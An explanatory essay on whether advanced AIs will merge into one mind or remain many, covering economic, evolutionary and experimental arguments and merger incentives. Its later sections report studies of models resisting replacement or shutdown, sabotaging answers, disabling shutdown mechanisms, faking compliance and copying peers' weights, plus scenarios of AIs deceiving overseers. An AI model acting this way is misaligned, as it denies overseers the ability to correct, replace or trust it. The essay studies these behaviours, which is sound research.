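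Dai replied that a single owner doesn't have to plan everything centrally. In an arrangement Hanson had described, each division runs like a separate company, and the chief executive steps in only in the rare cases where coordinating them would add value. The owner gets most of what a market offers, plus some gains that a market misses. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer face outside competition, so a bad one might survive because the company had no alternative to it. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and close if it lost money. Shah guessed that the loss of competition mattered little and came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem.

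I think the lack of outside competition could matter more than either of them allowed, because somebody has to judge whether each division is worth keeping.

A division's accounts depend on the prices the owner sets for trades within the company, and an owner with a mistaken idea of what is valuable will repeat the mistake in every division. In a market, a customer or investor with a different view can keep paying for an unpopular project. A single owner could copy this too, by promising each division a budget that headquarters can't take back, but the owner must keep that promise even when it believes a division is wasting the money.

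Shah also expected antitrust laws to stop such companies, but Dai thought competition between countries would weaken those laws. Shah asked what would make a less efficient country disappear if nobody invaded it. Dai conceded that nothing would, but expected the country to lose bargaining power until it had little say in how the universe turned out. Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

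### Whether selection favours a single mind

Dai's argument is about efficiency. In September 2026 Millidge approached the same question through evolution, asking which kinds of minds would survive intense competition. In his simplest model, each policy has a score S for how well it does, and its share of the population is proportional to e^(βS), where β is the strength of selection. If one policy scores 10 and another scores 9, the better one is about 2.7 times as common when β is 1 and about 22,000 times as common when β is 10. Under extreme selection, only the best policy and any that tie with it survive, perhaps because the tied policies differ from it in ways that don't affect success.

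Billions of years of evolution have not produced one organism that displaces all the others. Millidge explains this mainly by frequency-dependent selection, in which an organism's success depends on what other organisms are doing. A predator that becomes very good at hunting one kind of prey soon has less of it to hunt, and the surviving prey evolve defences, which makes room for different predators. Where this produces a stable mixture, stronger selection preserves the mixture because it reverses any departure more quickly.

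Niches no longer protect less intelligent agents if more intelligence wins whatever everyone else is doing. Humans can't outfight a bear or outswim a dolphin, but they can build guns and submarines. Millidge describes a condition called strategy stealing, under which a more intelligent agent can do everything a less intelligent one can, and more. Such an agent would create its own specialist for each niche, leaving none for others.

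Millidge gives several reasons why strategy stealing might fail:

- Extra intelligence costs resources, and at some point it may cost more than it earns.
- Some strategies depend on who is using them. A person cleverer than a president can issue the same orders, but nobody will obey them.
- A generally more intelligent mind may still be worse than a specialist at some tasks, although AIs can probably create specialists more easily than people can become them.

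He uses the term "internalization gap" for the benefits of independence that a single mind can't reproduce by running similar minds inside itself. Independence brings no competitive advantage if the gap is zero, but several principals could outperform one if it is large. Dai's company with independent divisions is an attempt to close this gap, and Shah's worry about competition is a reason to think some of it would remain. Millidge also notes that better communication makes it easier both to bring a capability inside one mind and to buy it from another, so he doesn't know which effect will be larger.

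Millidge had earlier argued that specialisation would become increasingly important, but he now considers that forecast fairly convincingly refuted, because large general systems have become more dominant as they have become more intelligent. He thinks few intrinsic barriers to a singleton will remain if this trend continues indefinitely. The trend weakens the idea that small agents will survive by specialising, but it does not show that the owners of large models will merge, since a dozen rival companies can each own a general model.

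### The case for diverse minds

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that major discoveries will come from diverse groups of AIs, not from a single superintelligence. Diverse groups try more approaches and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. They can also divide the work, with some members checking evidence carefully while others pursue unlikely ideas. For example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid for decades, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept investigating bacteria anyway and turned out to be right.

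The mathematical part of their case comes from a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It describes conditions under which a diverse group beats a group of the best individual problem solvers. For example, suppose three AIs are improving a drug that scores 60 out of 100:

- A can raise the score from 60 to 80, then gets stuck.
- B can't improve a drug that scores 60, but can raise one from 80 to 90.
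- C can only raise a drug from 90 to 100.

Working alone, agent A scores higher than B or C, but ten copies of A will stop at a score of 80. If A, B and C take turns, they reach 100. The best individual agents often resemble each other, so they tend to get stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem assumes most of what it seems to prove. It requires that somebody in the pool can improve on any solution short of the best. A large enough random group will almost certainly include the people it needs, while copies of one person won't. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises an improvement. If C persuaded the others to accept a worse drug, taking turns could make the result worse. The theorem identifies a real way for diversity to help, but it doesn't show how often real problems meet its conditions.

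More importantly for mergers, A, B and C would reach 100 just as easily if they all worked for one principal. Singer and Garzino Demo include such an arrangement among their proposals, in which a lead agent divides a project among specialists. They doubt that one model can supply enough diversity by playing different roles, because all its roles share the same gaps in knowledge. But a single principal could train several models with different data and designs. Dai thought AIs would have an advantage here over digital copies of human brains. Giving each task to the most suitable human mind would create a workforce with many different values, whereas copies of one AI could probably specialise and keep the same goals.

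Singer and Garzino Demo come closest to showing a need for several principals when they describe "scientific ecosystems", in which groups of AIs have separate or even competing goals. A cautious manager might stop a strange idea before anyone had time to develop it, but in an ecosystem another group could keep working on it. A single owner faces the same problem in protecting a division it thinks is wasting money, and this problem seems the most likely source of a lasting internalization gap.

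*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that the idea of a single, enormous mind is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the whole economy, but the accounting system achieved more than he could have alone. This example supports the claim that many workers outperform one, but it doesn't favour many principals, since the scribe could have served a single temple or king for his whole career.

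Their evidence from AI may even support the other side. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates between different perspectives, which they call a "society of thought", even though developers rewarded the models only for correct answers. They also report that encouraging these debates makes the models more accurate. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, a single principal can get at least some of the benefits of a group without independent partners.

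Evans and colleagues give a stronger reason for separate principals in discussing government. They propose that AIs with different values should check one another, so that a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system. An auditor controlled by the company would be much less useful. These checks protect people from abuse of power, but they need not make the auditors or the companies more productive, so a singleton that didn't want to be checked could do without separate auditors.

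### What experiments with teams have found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Single agents and teams had the same tools and similar computing budgets. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change when a team did the task |
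|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software engineering | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so an 81% gain in financial analysis means a rise from 35% to 63%. Teams did well there because one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations. In *Minecraft*, each step depended on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

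In one study, teams of agents rarely did better than a single agent that already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern lasts, teams will help less on any given task as models improve, though people will also give the models harder tasks. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the best available, and two of the six tests used only 20 problems for each combination.

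Coordination took many extra turns even though the agents had no conflicting goals. Single agents took about 7 turns per task, teams with a central coordinator took 28, and teams whose members could also talk directly to each other took 44. According to a curve Kim and colleagues fitted to the averages, doubling a team from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns. This is some support for Hanson and Shah, who thought agents with the same goals could still coordinate badly. It also suggests that c in the model of company size may not fall as far as Dai expected, at least while agents communicate by writing messages.

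Tran and Kiela (2026) found in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that much of the apparent benefit of teams comes from using more computing power. They gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model writes while reasoning, to answer questions that required linking several facts. With 500 tokens, single agents answered 39.0% correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for pairs that debated and 34.2% for teams that split the question into parts. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but neither approach could reason usefully with so few.

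Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. A message based on a set of documents can't contain more information about the answer than the documents themselves. An agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only other agents' summaries. But real models sometimes overlook facts in long documents, and in that case a team that divides up the reading may do better.

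Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found a similar problem with how researchers measure teams. In one study, a model answering once got 67.0% of questions right, five copies that debated got 71.5%, and five copies that answered separately got 74.7% when the most common answer was used. The debating team's gain over a single answer therefore doesn't show that working together helped. Across the studies, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single models given several attempts or a similar budget.

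Agents can gain information from each other only if they know different things. Suppose three agents each see one digit, 0 or 1, hidden from the others, and must say whether the total is odd. One or two agents can do no better than guessing, but all three together can always answer correctly. Agents may still find it hard to share what they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different pieces of evidence and let them debate, they did worse than random guessing among four answers.

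Larger teams also use more tokens in total. In the app-development tasks in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, both token use per agent and the total increased.

In all these experiments, researchers gave every agent the same task. The agents owned nothing and couldn't refuse to take part. The results can help a principal decide how to organise its workers, and they suggest that it should often use fewer of them. The experiments didn't test whether two principals would do better than one.

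### When different models make the same mistakes

A group of independent minds is most useful when its members make different mistakes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) studies the choice between using a fixed budget for one stronger agent and dividing it among many weaker ones. Suppose an agent's average squared error is inversely proportional to the square root of its computing power. An agent with four units of computing power has half the error of an agent with one unit. If four one-unit agents make unrelated errors, averaging their estimates gives a quarter of one member's error, so the group is more accurate than the four-unit agent. But if the correlation between their errors is r, the group's error is r + (1 − r)/4 times that of one member. When r is greater than one third, the four-unit agent is more accurate.

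Current models make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but voting couldn't identify which model was right.

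Separate ownership doesn't prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. Choosing a more varied group of models may help a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference could be due to chance.

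These findings weaken the case for plurality as it exists today, because a dozen companies with similar models provide much less than a dozen independent opinions. They also make variety harder for a single principal to achieve, because it would have to train models that are really different, and dividing its computing power among them would make each one smaller.

### How distance limits a single mind

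Even a perfectly organised mind can't send messages faster than light. The delay matters more to a mind that thinks quickly, because it can do more thinking while it waits. For a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, the delays would feel like this:

| Message sent to | One-way delay | Equivalent wait at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| The other side of the Earth, by cable | 0.1 seconds | Under 2 minutes |
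| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 15 days |
| Neptune | 4 hours | 5 to 6 months |
| The nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.2 years | 4,200 years |

Communication delay is a minor obstacle to a single mind on Earth. Genewein and colleagues point out that human organisations need many layers of management partly because a chief executive can talk to only a few people, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. Millidge thinks one mind could also control the solar system, because empires in the age of sail held together even though messages took months. However, many of those empires' colonies eventually broke away.

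A copy near Neptune would have to act alone for months, but it would become a separate principal only if its goals changed and nobody could correct them or take back its resources. Over interstellar distances, a single mind would have to rely almost entirely on having built its distant parts correctly.

### Observations that should move each side

The most useful experiment would compare three groups with the same models, information and total computing power. In the first, a single coordinator would control the whole budget. In the second, the agents would have different goals, own their budgets, keep what they earned and be free to refuse any deal. In the third, a single owner would imitate the second group by giving its divisions separate budgets. The groups would work for months on open-ended problems, such as designing new materials, where nobody knows in advance which approach will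 succeed.

If the independently owned agents clearly beat both of the other groups, people who expect consolidation should become much less confident, because independence would have benefits that one owner couldn't copy. If the imitation market did as well as the real one, the internalization gap would look small, and the case for many principals would have to rest on something other than performance. If the central coordinator won by a wide margin, and its lead grew as the groups got larger, that would be strong evidence for Dai's view.

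The size of companies will also provide evidence. If Dai is right, the most efficient companies will become much larger and spread into unrelated industries as AIs replace managers and staff. If AI-run companies instead stayed small and bought most of what they needed from one another, cheaper trade would seem to matter more than cheaper management. Researchers would have to allow for competition law, which could keep companies small even if size made them more efficient.

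Coordination overhead inside teams is worth measuring again with each generation of models. If doubling a team's size at most doubled the number of turns it took, one of the main limits on large minds would be disappearing. The prediction that many agents will last would be stronger if models from different developers began to make different mistakes, and if groups of them regularly solved problems that the best single model couldn't solve with the same computing power.

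## Whether agents value remaining distinct

Even if agents could check one another perfectly and one large mind outperformed many, an agent might refuse to merge because it wanted to stay separate. That depends partly on whether its goal refers to the agent itself.

Suppose two AIs, P and Q, each make 100 paperclips a day, and a successor running both their factories would make 250. P has an impersonal goal. It wants more paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, so it agrees to merge because 250 is more than the 200 they make separately. Q has an indexical goal. It wants to make more paperclips itself. If Q regards the successor as a different agent, it refuses, because it expects to make none after the merger. If it regards the successor as itself, it agrees, because it expects to make 250. If it gives itself partial credit for the successor's work, it agrees only when that credit is at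 least 40%, or 100 of the 250 paperclips.

Training may not determine which kind of goal an AI acquires. An AI that earns a reward whenever it finishes a task could learn to want the task finished, or to want to finish it itself. As long as nobody else can do the task, both goals lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward. The difference would appear only when the AI could hand the work to something better at it.

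### Four reasons to refuse a merger

An agent could resist a merger for any of four reasons, and each leaves room for a different kind of deal.

| Reason to refuse | What the agent protects | Merger it could still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Survival for its own sake | Its continued existence | One whose successor it regards as itself |
| Goal protection | The chance that its goal succeeds | Any merger that serves the goal better |
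| Loyalty to a human | That person's interests or control | One that the person approves |
| A value on there being many minds | The existence of independent minds | One that leaves enough of them elsewhere |

Writers on AI risk have mostly discussed self-preservation as a means to other ends. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and later Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep running, because an agent that has stopped can't pursue anything. But the agent loses this reason when something else will pursue its goal better. For example, a courier who cares only about delivering a letter will avoid traffic accidents, but will also hand the letter to a faster courier.

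An AI might instead value survival for its own sake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that people could deliberately give an AI this goal, either because they would welcome the replacement of humanity or because they want to interact with something more human-like. The second motive seems more likely, since companies already sell AI companions.

Millidge suggests training AIs to value individuality, which could lead an AI to oppose even mergers between strangers. However, an AI that only liked variety could accept consolidation, since one successor could run billions of different minds for different jobs. Those minds would lack what Millidge calls sovereignty. A mind is sovereign over a part of itself if no larger mind is able to change that part. So an AI has a reason to oppose consolidation only if it values minds that nobody else can rewrite.

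### When protecting a goal means changing it

Goal protection looks like a serious barrier to merging, because a merged agent no longer pursues exactly what either parent wanted. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* why an AI normally keeps its goal. A paperclip maker considering a switch to thumbtacks has to judge the switch by its current goal, and keeping that goal will usually lead to more paperclips.

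When other agents can see an AI's goal, changing it can affect how they treat the AI in ways that pretending to change it cannot. The AI gains from the change only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe what it wants. Otherwise, it can do at least as well by keeping its goal and acting as though it had changed. An AI far stronger than everyone else does not have this reason to change its goal.

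Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. An AI that visibly rewrites itself to hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, but if both agents do this, they will get nothing. Changing goals can also support cooperation, as when a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance through a value handshake, adopting a shared goal that gives each product half the weight. Protecting its original goal therefore doesn't by itself prevent an agent from merging, as long as the merger serves that goal.

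A merger that passes this test may still lead to disaster later. In Miller and colleagues' story, the two allies meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

| Situation | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value to the allies, with half weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied and left alone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Allied and at war | 20 | 20 | 20 |
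| Allies give in | 0 | 90 | 45 |

The allies would rather give in than fight a war, so they give in. The former paperclip maker ends up with no paperclips and a goal that opposes them, although it agreed to both changes and each looked worthwhile by the goal it held at the time. It could have protected itself by requiring in the first deal that later changes also serve its original goal. But a partner might distrust that rule, because an agent whose old goal still has power over its new one might find a way to erase the new goal.

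An AI would do better still if it could convince its partners that it had changed when it hadn't. It could also change sincerely after hiding code that would later restore its old goal. The new version wouldn't want that to happen, so it would have to devote resources to searching itself for hidden code.

Merging also requires openness about one's goals, and the ability to lie can be worth keeping. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. The AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and always raids, so the AI loses 20. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, and the attacker can infer from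 silence that the castle is weak. The AI then loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average.

### Whether a merged agent's parents survive

An agent that values its own survival has to decide whether a merger would end its existence. In *Personal Identity* (1971), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a human version of this question, in which two people fuse into one. The new person keeps their compatible traits. Opposite tastes of equal strength cancel out, so if one person loved red hair and the other hated it just as much, the new person is indifferent to it.

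Parfit concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and that what matters in survival comes in degrees. Fusion changes only some of a person's traits and desires, and people often welcome such changes. They could also choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a spouse. Parfit thought that some people would regard fusion as death because they assume that one either survives completely or not at all.

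*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) quotes later work in which Parfit argued that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit counted connectedness as strong when it includes at least about half the direct links that an ordinary person has from one day to the next.

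By this standard, AIs could survive a merger better or worse than people would. A successor could keep every memory of both parents, since one set of memories needn't replace the other. But giving more weight to one parent's goals means giving less to the other's. If ten agents merge on equal terms, each might keep all its memories but have only a tenth of the influence over the successor's goals. If the parents instead design a successor from scratch, it might inherit the goals they agreed on but none of their memories or habits.

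How much an AI loses in a merger therefore depends on what it takes itself to be. An AI that identifies with its memories could survive almost completely, while one that identifies with its particular neural network wouldn't survive at all. The parties can also bargain over how much of each agent the successor preserves. Suppose an agent would gain 5 points from merging and counts the complete end of its existence as a loss of 10. If the successor preserves nothing of it, the agent refuses. If the successor preserves 60% of what the agent values in its survival, the loss from ceasing to be distinct (D) falls to 4, and the merger is worthwhile. Since storing another agent's memories may take few resources, a partner would have good reason to offer to preserve them.

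### An owner's veto

Loyalty to a human is harder to overcome with incentives. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai's definition of a corrigible AI requires its successors and subagents to accept human correction too. So a corrigible AI, which cannot merge with AIs that refuse correction, also cannot get around that rule by building an uncorrectable successor, handing over all its resources and switching off.

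Even two correctable AIs may be unable to merge if they answer to different people. Suppose one company can shut down A and another can shut down B. If either company can shut down the successor alone, each can also shut down whatever the other contributed to it. If shutdown requires both companies, each loses the power it had to shut down its AI alone. Either arrangement could work, but both companies would have to accept it. The merger would in effect be between the companies, because an AI that answers to an owner isn't a principal.

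Corrigibility would therefore keep AIs separate only as long as their owners wanted this and the AIs really obeyed them. In *AI 2027*, both governments approve the joint successor because their AIs deceive them about its goals. Corrigible AIs might also lose to AIs that merge freely, as Dai feared. That depends on how many unrestricted AIs there are and how much merging helps. If merging adds only a few percent to what an AI can do, governments could forbid it and accept the loss.

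Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of that model's attitudes, including whether it endorses the company's written description of its intended values. For the passage on accepting correction, Opus 5 suggested edits 80% of the time, extending it to resist clever arguments against the model's commitment to safety. An argument for merging with an unrestricted AI would presumably be one such argument. These edits are some evidence of how a current model regards correction, but they don't show how it would act if offered a merger.

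### Competition against agents that refuse

Agents that insist on their own survival may lose to agents that don't. Shulman examined this possibility for emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. An employer could save an emulated worker when it was most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times over, but copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

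In a competitive market, owners would keep copying emulations until wages fell to the cost of running the hardware. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let superorganisms outbid other emulations for computing power. Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. Suppose a surprise attack would completely destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. In a nation of individuals who care about themselves, each would face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could treat the loss much like the routine deletion and replacement of its members.

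Some people might already accept deletion on these terms. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Emulations could also encourage their copies to care about the group. If A is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, A has a reason to make B and C care about each other.

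Shulman's argument shows how selection could eliminate copies that value their own survival, but not that two superorganisms with different aims would merge. Shulman proposes that they police each other with joint inspection teams of copies from each side. After each tour, the inspectors would return to an earlier saved state so they couldn't take secrets home. Many superorganisms could form a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense this way while keeping their own aims, as parties to a treaty do.

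Selection could still act on whole groups that refuse to merge. If such a group's resources grow 1% less each year than those of its merged rivals, its size relative to theirs halves in about 69 years and falls to about 1/23,000 of its starting value after 1,000 years. The group may be richer than ever in absolute terms, but it has almost no influence over shared decisions and may be unable to defend itself.

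Miller and colleagues expect extreme competition to change what agents want as well. Each AI could gain a slight advantage by replacing part of its original goal with one that made it a better ally or a more effective bargainer. In time the survivors would have nearly the same utility function, and a preference for independence would last only if it helped them compete. They expect this process to be slower when agents form a coalition by adopting parts of one another's goals, because each agent then gives up weight on its own goal only in return for a partner taking some of it on.

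### Slack, sovereignty and distance

Unless competition is strict enough, preferences that reduce performance can survive. Suppose performance falls by ½λx² when a trait is a distance x from its best value, and an agent survives selection if its performance is within ε of the best possible. This margin, ε, is called slack, and it lets the trait vary by up to √(2ε/λ) in either direction. If λ is 100 times smaller for one trait than for another, that trait can vary ten times as far. Millidge uses this reasoning to explain how a great deal of individuality could survive in traits that barely affect success, even under strong selection.

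Refusing to merge is a single choice, so an agent needs enough slack to cover everything it loses by refusing. In the earlier model of company size, independent traders produced between 84% and 98% as much as a single owner, depending on how costly trade was, so independence would need slack of between 2% and 16%. Laws that protected property could provide that slack by stopping larger agents from seizing what smaller ones own. A singleton would have the most slack, because it would have no competitors. It could maintain many minds if it valued them, but they would exist only with its permission.

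Distance can give agents sovereignty that doesn't depend on anyone's permission. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate some regions so far that nothing in one can affect the other. Even where contact remains possible, a colony that hears from its origin once every million years has plenty of time to develop its own aims. The colony may see this as sovereignty, while the mind that founded it may see something like cancer, in which cells escape the body's control. If the founder can make its goals permanent in every colony, even regions that can never meet will pursue the same ends. Within the solar system, distances are too short to do much to protect an agent's independence.

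### How current models identify themselves

An AI can't value its own survival without some idea of what it is. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends an experiment from another paper, *The Artificial Self*, to test how firmly five models hold such ideas. Each model's system prompt (its standing instructions) assigned it an identity, such as its weights (its trained parameters), a single conversation, a collective, a lineage of versions, or a character with stable values. The model then rated on a five-point scale how much it would like to switch to each of several other identities. Some descriptions contained deliberate contradictions.

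Over 4,200 trials, the models gave every coherent identity a higher average rating than its contradictory counterpart. But models assigned a contradictory identity usually preferred it anyway, rating it highest on average in 36 of 48 setups and second in the other 12. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 preferred their assigned identity every time. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions and sometimes rejected the identity, but at other times it explained them away, for example by calling the tension productive. It explained away contradictions only in its own assigned identity.

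These preferences suggest that D could be largely a design choice. A developer could make an AI more willing to merge by telling it that it is a set of values, which a successor can inherit, or less willing by telling it that it is one particular network. However, while the experiment shows that models tend to endorse the identity they start with, it didn't test whether they would give up anything to keep it.

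### Whether models protect themselves and one another

A better test would put a model's survival in conflict with something else. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by asking them to decide whether a company should replace one AI with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model faced the same 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the AI already in use and once as its proposed replacement. A model showed self-preservation bias when it argued for keeping the old AI in the first role but for installing the new one in the second.

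Thirteen of the 23 models showed this bias in more than 40% of scenarios. Grok 4 Fast without reasoning had the highest rate, at 77.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at 3.5%. Biased models tended to cite risks and switching costs when they faced replacement, but dismiss them when they would be the replacement. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, which made a biased choice easier to justify.

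Small changes to the prompt had large effects. The researchers tried several on two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

| Added to the prompt | Bias when answering directly | Bias when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will give its answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
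| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Describing the replacement as a continuation of the old model reduced the bias, as one would expect if models count such a successor as partly themselves. The reasoning model's bias fell from 33.2% to 16.7%, but its results varied between runs by almost as much, which weakens the evidence. The smaller fall in the other version is more convincing because its results were much steadier. The reasoning model was also less biased when it knew it was being tested, so its low scores may understate its bias.

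Migliarini and colleagues then used real models' names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although the Claude model had better scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If future agents have similar preferences, that would be a second reason, besides easier verification, for mergers to begin within families of related AIs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted nearly every challenger, including some with worse scores. Its low bias may therefore reflect deference more than good judgment, and an agent like that would be easy to talk into a bad merger.

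Shutdown experiments are harder to interpret. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that models in Palisade's tests resisted shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told not to interfere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argue that such results may come from conflicting instructions. The models also had unfinished work, so they may have wanted to finish a task more than to survive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes more generally that avoiding shutdown doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive. The motive matters here because an agent that only wanted its work done would not object to a successor that did it better.

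Models sometimes protect each other too. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) told eight models about their past dealings with another AI but never asked them to protect it. All eight did so in some tests. They made deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply or copied the other AI's weights elsewhere. The behaviour was more common when the other AI had been cooperative, with rates of up to 99%. Models also protected themselves more when another AI was present.

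A wish that other minds survive would be a reason to oppose a merger that deleted them, though it could equally help AIs form a coalition against their owners. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) suggests that models that seem to have this wish may instead be applying their safety training against causing harm, and treating the deletion of a useful AI as harm. Such a model might not object to a merger that archived both parents.

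In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang distinguishes these cases from one in which a model fakes agreement with its training to keep its preferences from being changed. Such a model is protecting its goals and needn't be attached to a particular network. This matters for mergers because an agent that guards its goals will accept a good enough compromise, while an agent attached to its own existence may refuse every offer.

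### What training can change

Early results suggested that ordinary training could strengthen self-preservation. In 2023, Perez and colleagues found that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. More recent training has worked against self-preservation. In May 2026, Anthropic described teaching models a written specification on the subject. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about replacement. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports that the trained models accepted their own impermanence and recognised a bias towards self-preservation in their reasoning.

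The effect on behaviour appears large. According to TokenFeed's *AI behaves better when it understands why it should*, the rate of harmful behaviour in scenarios involving blackmail, data theft or self-preservation at human expense fell from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. The figures combine these scenarios, so they don't measure the wish to survive separately.

Models' statements about themselves are a poor test of whether such training has worked. Anthropic's *Deprecation commitments* reports that Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence in fictional test scenarios. Anthropic later asked Claude Opus 5 which improvements to its situation it would trade some usefulness for, and avoiding retirement ranked last. Mowshowitz doubts that this ranking reflects what the model wants, partly because keeping its memories also ranked very low, even though Claude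 had tried to preserve itself by writing itself memories. In 74% of cases, Opus 5 warned that it might be answering positively only because of its training.

Developers want to be able to correct and retire AIs, so they have good reason to train them to accept replacement. If the training works, it also removes one of the main reasons for an AI to refuse a merger. An AI that accepted replacement but stayed loyal to its owners would still need their permission to merge. If it stopped being loyal but still accepted replacement, its attitude to itself would give it no reason to stay separate.

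### Measuring the price of staying separate

The most informative experiment would measure how much an AI values remaining distinct. Researchers could give an AI a project lasting months, then offer to hand it to a successor that would do it better. They could vary how much better to find the smallest improvement for which the AI would step aside. An AI that handed over the work for a 1% improvement would have almost no attachment to being the one who does it. D would be large if the AI stepped aside only for a successor that would produce twice as much, or refused however much better the successor was.

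The researchers would then have to find out what the AI was protecting. They could offer to preserve its memories, describe the successor as a continuation of the AI, or get its owner's approval. If it agreed once its memories were safe, a merger might need only good archives. If it agreed only with its owner's approval, the number of lasting agents would depend on the owners. People who expect consolidation should become much less confident if leading AIs kept refusing however the merger was described, even when refusing seriously set back their other goals, and if they still refused after retraining and when they didn't suspect a test.

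If an agent's preference for remaining distinct disappeared when someone changed a sentence in the prompt, that would be evidence for merging. So would two companies or governments each giving up sole control of an AI to build a shared one, because it would show that keeping AIs correctable doesn't require keeping them apart. If AI-run businesses that refused to combine kept their market share for many years without legal protection, competitive pressure would be weak enough for independent agents to last. If they steadily lost share to businesses that combined, valuing independence would probably only delay consolidation.
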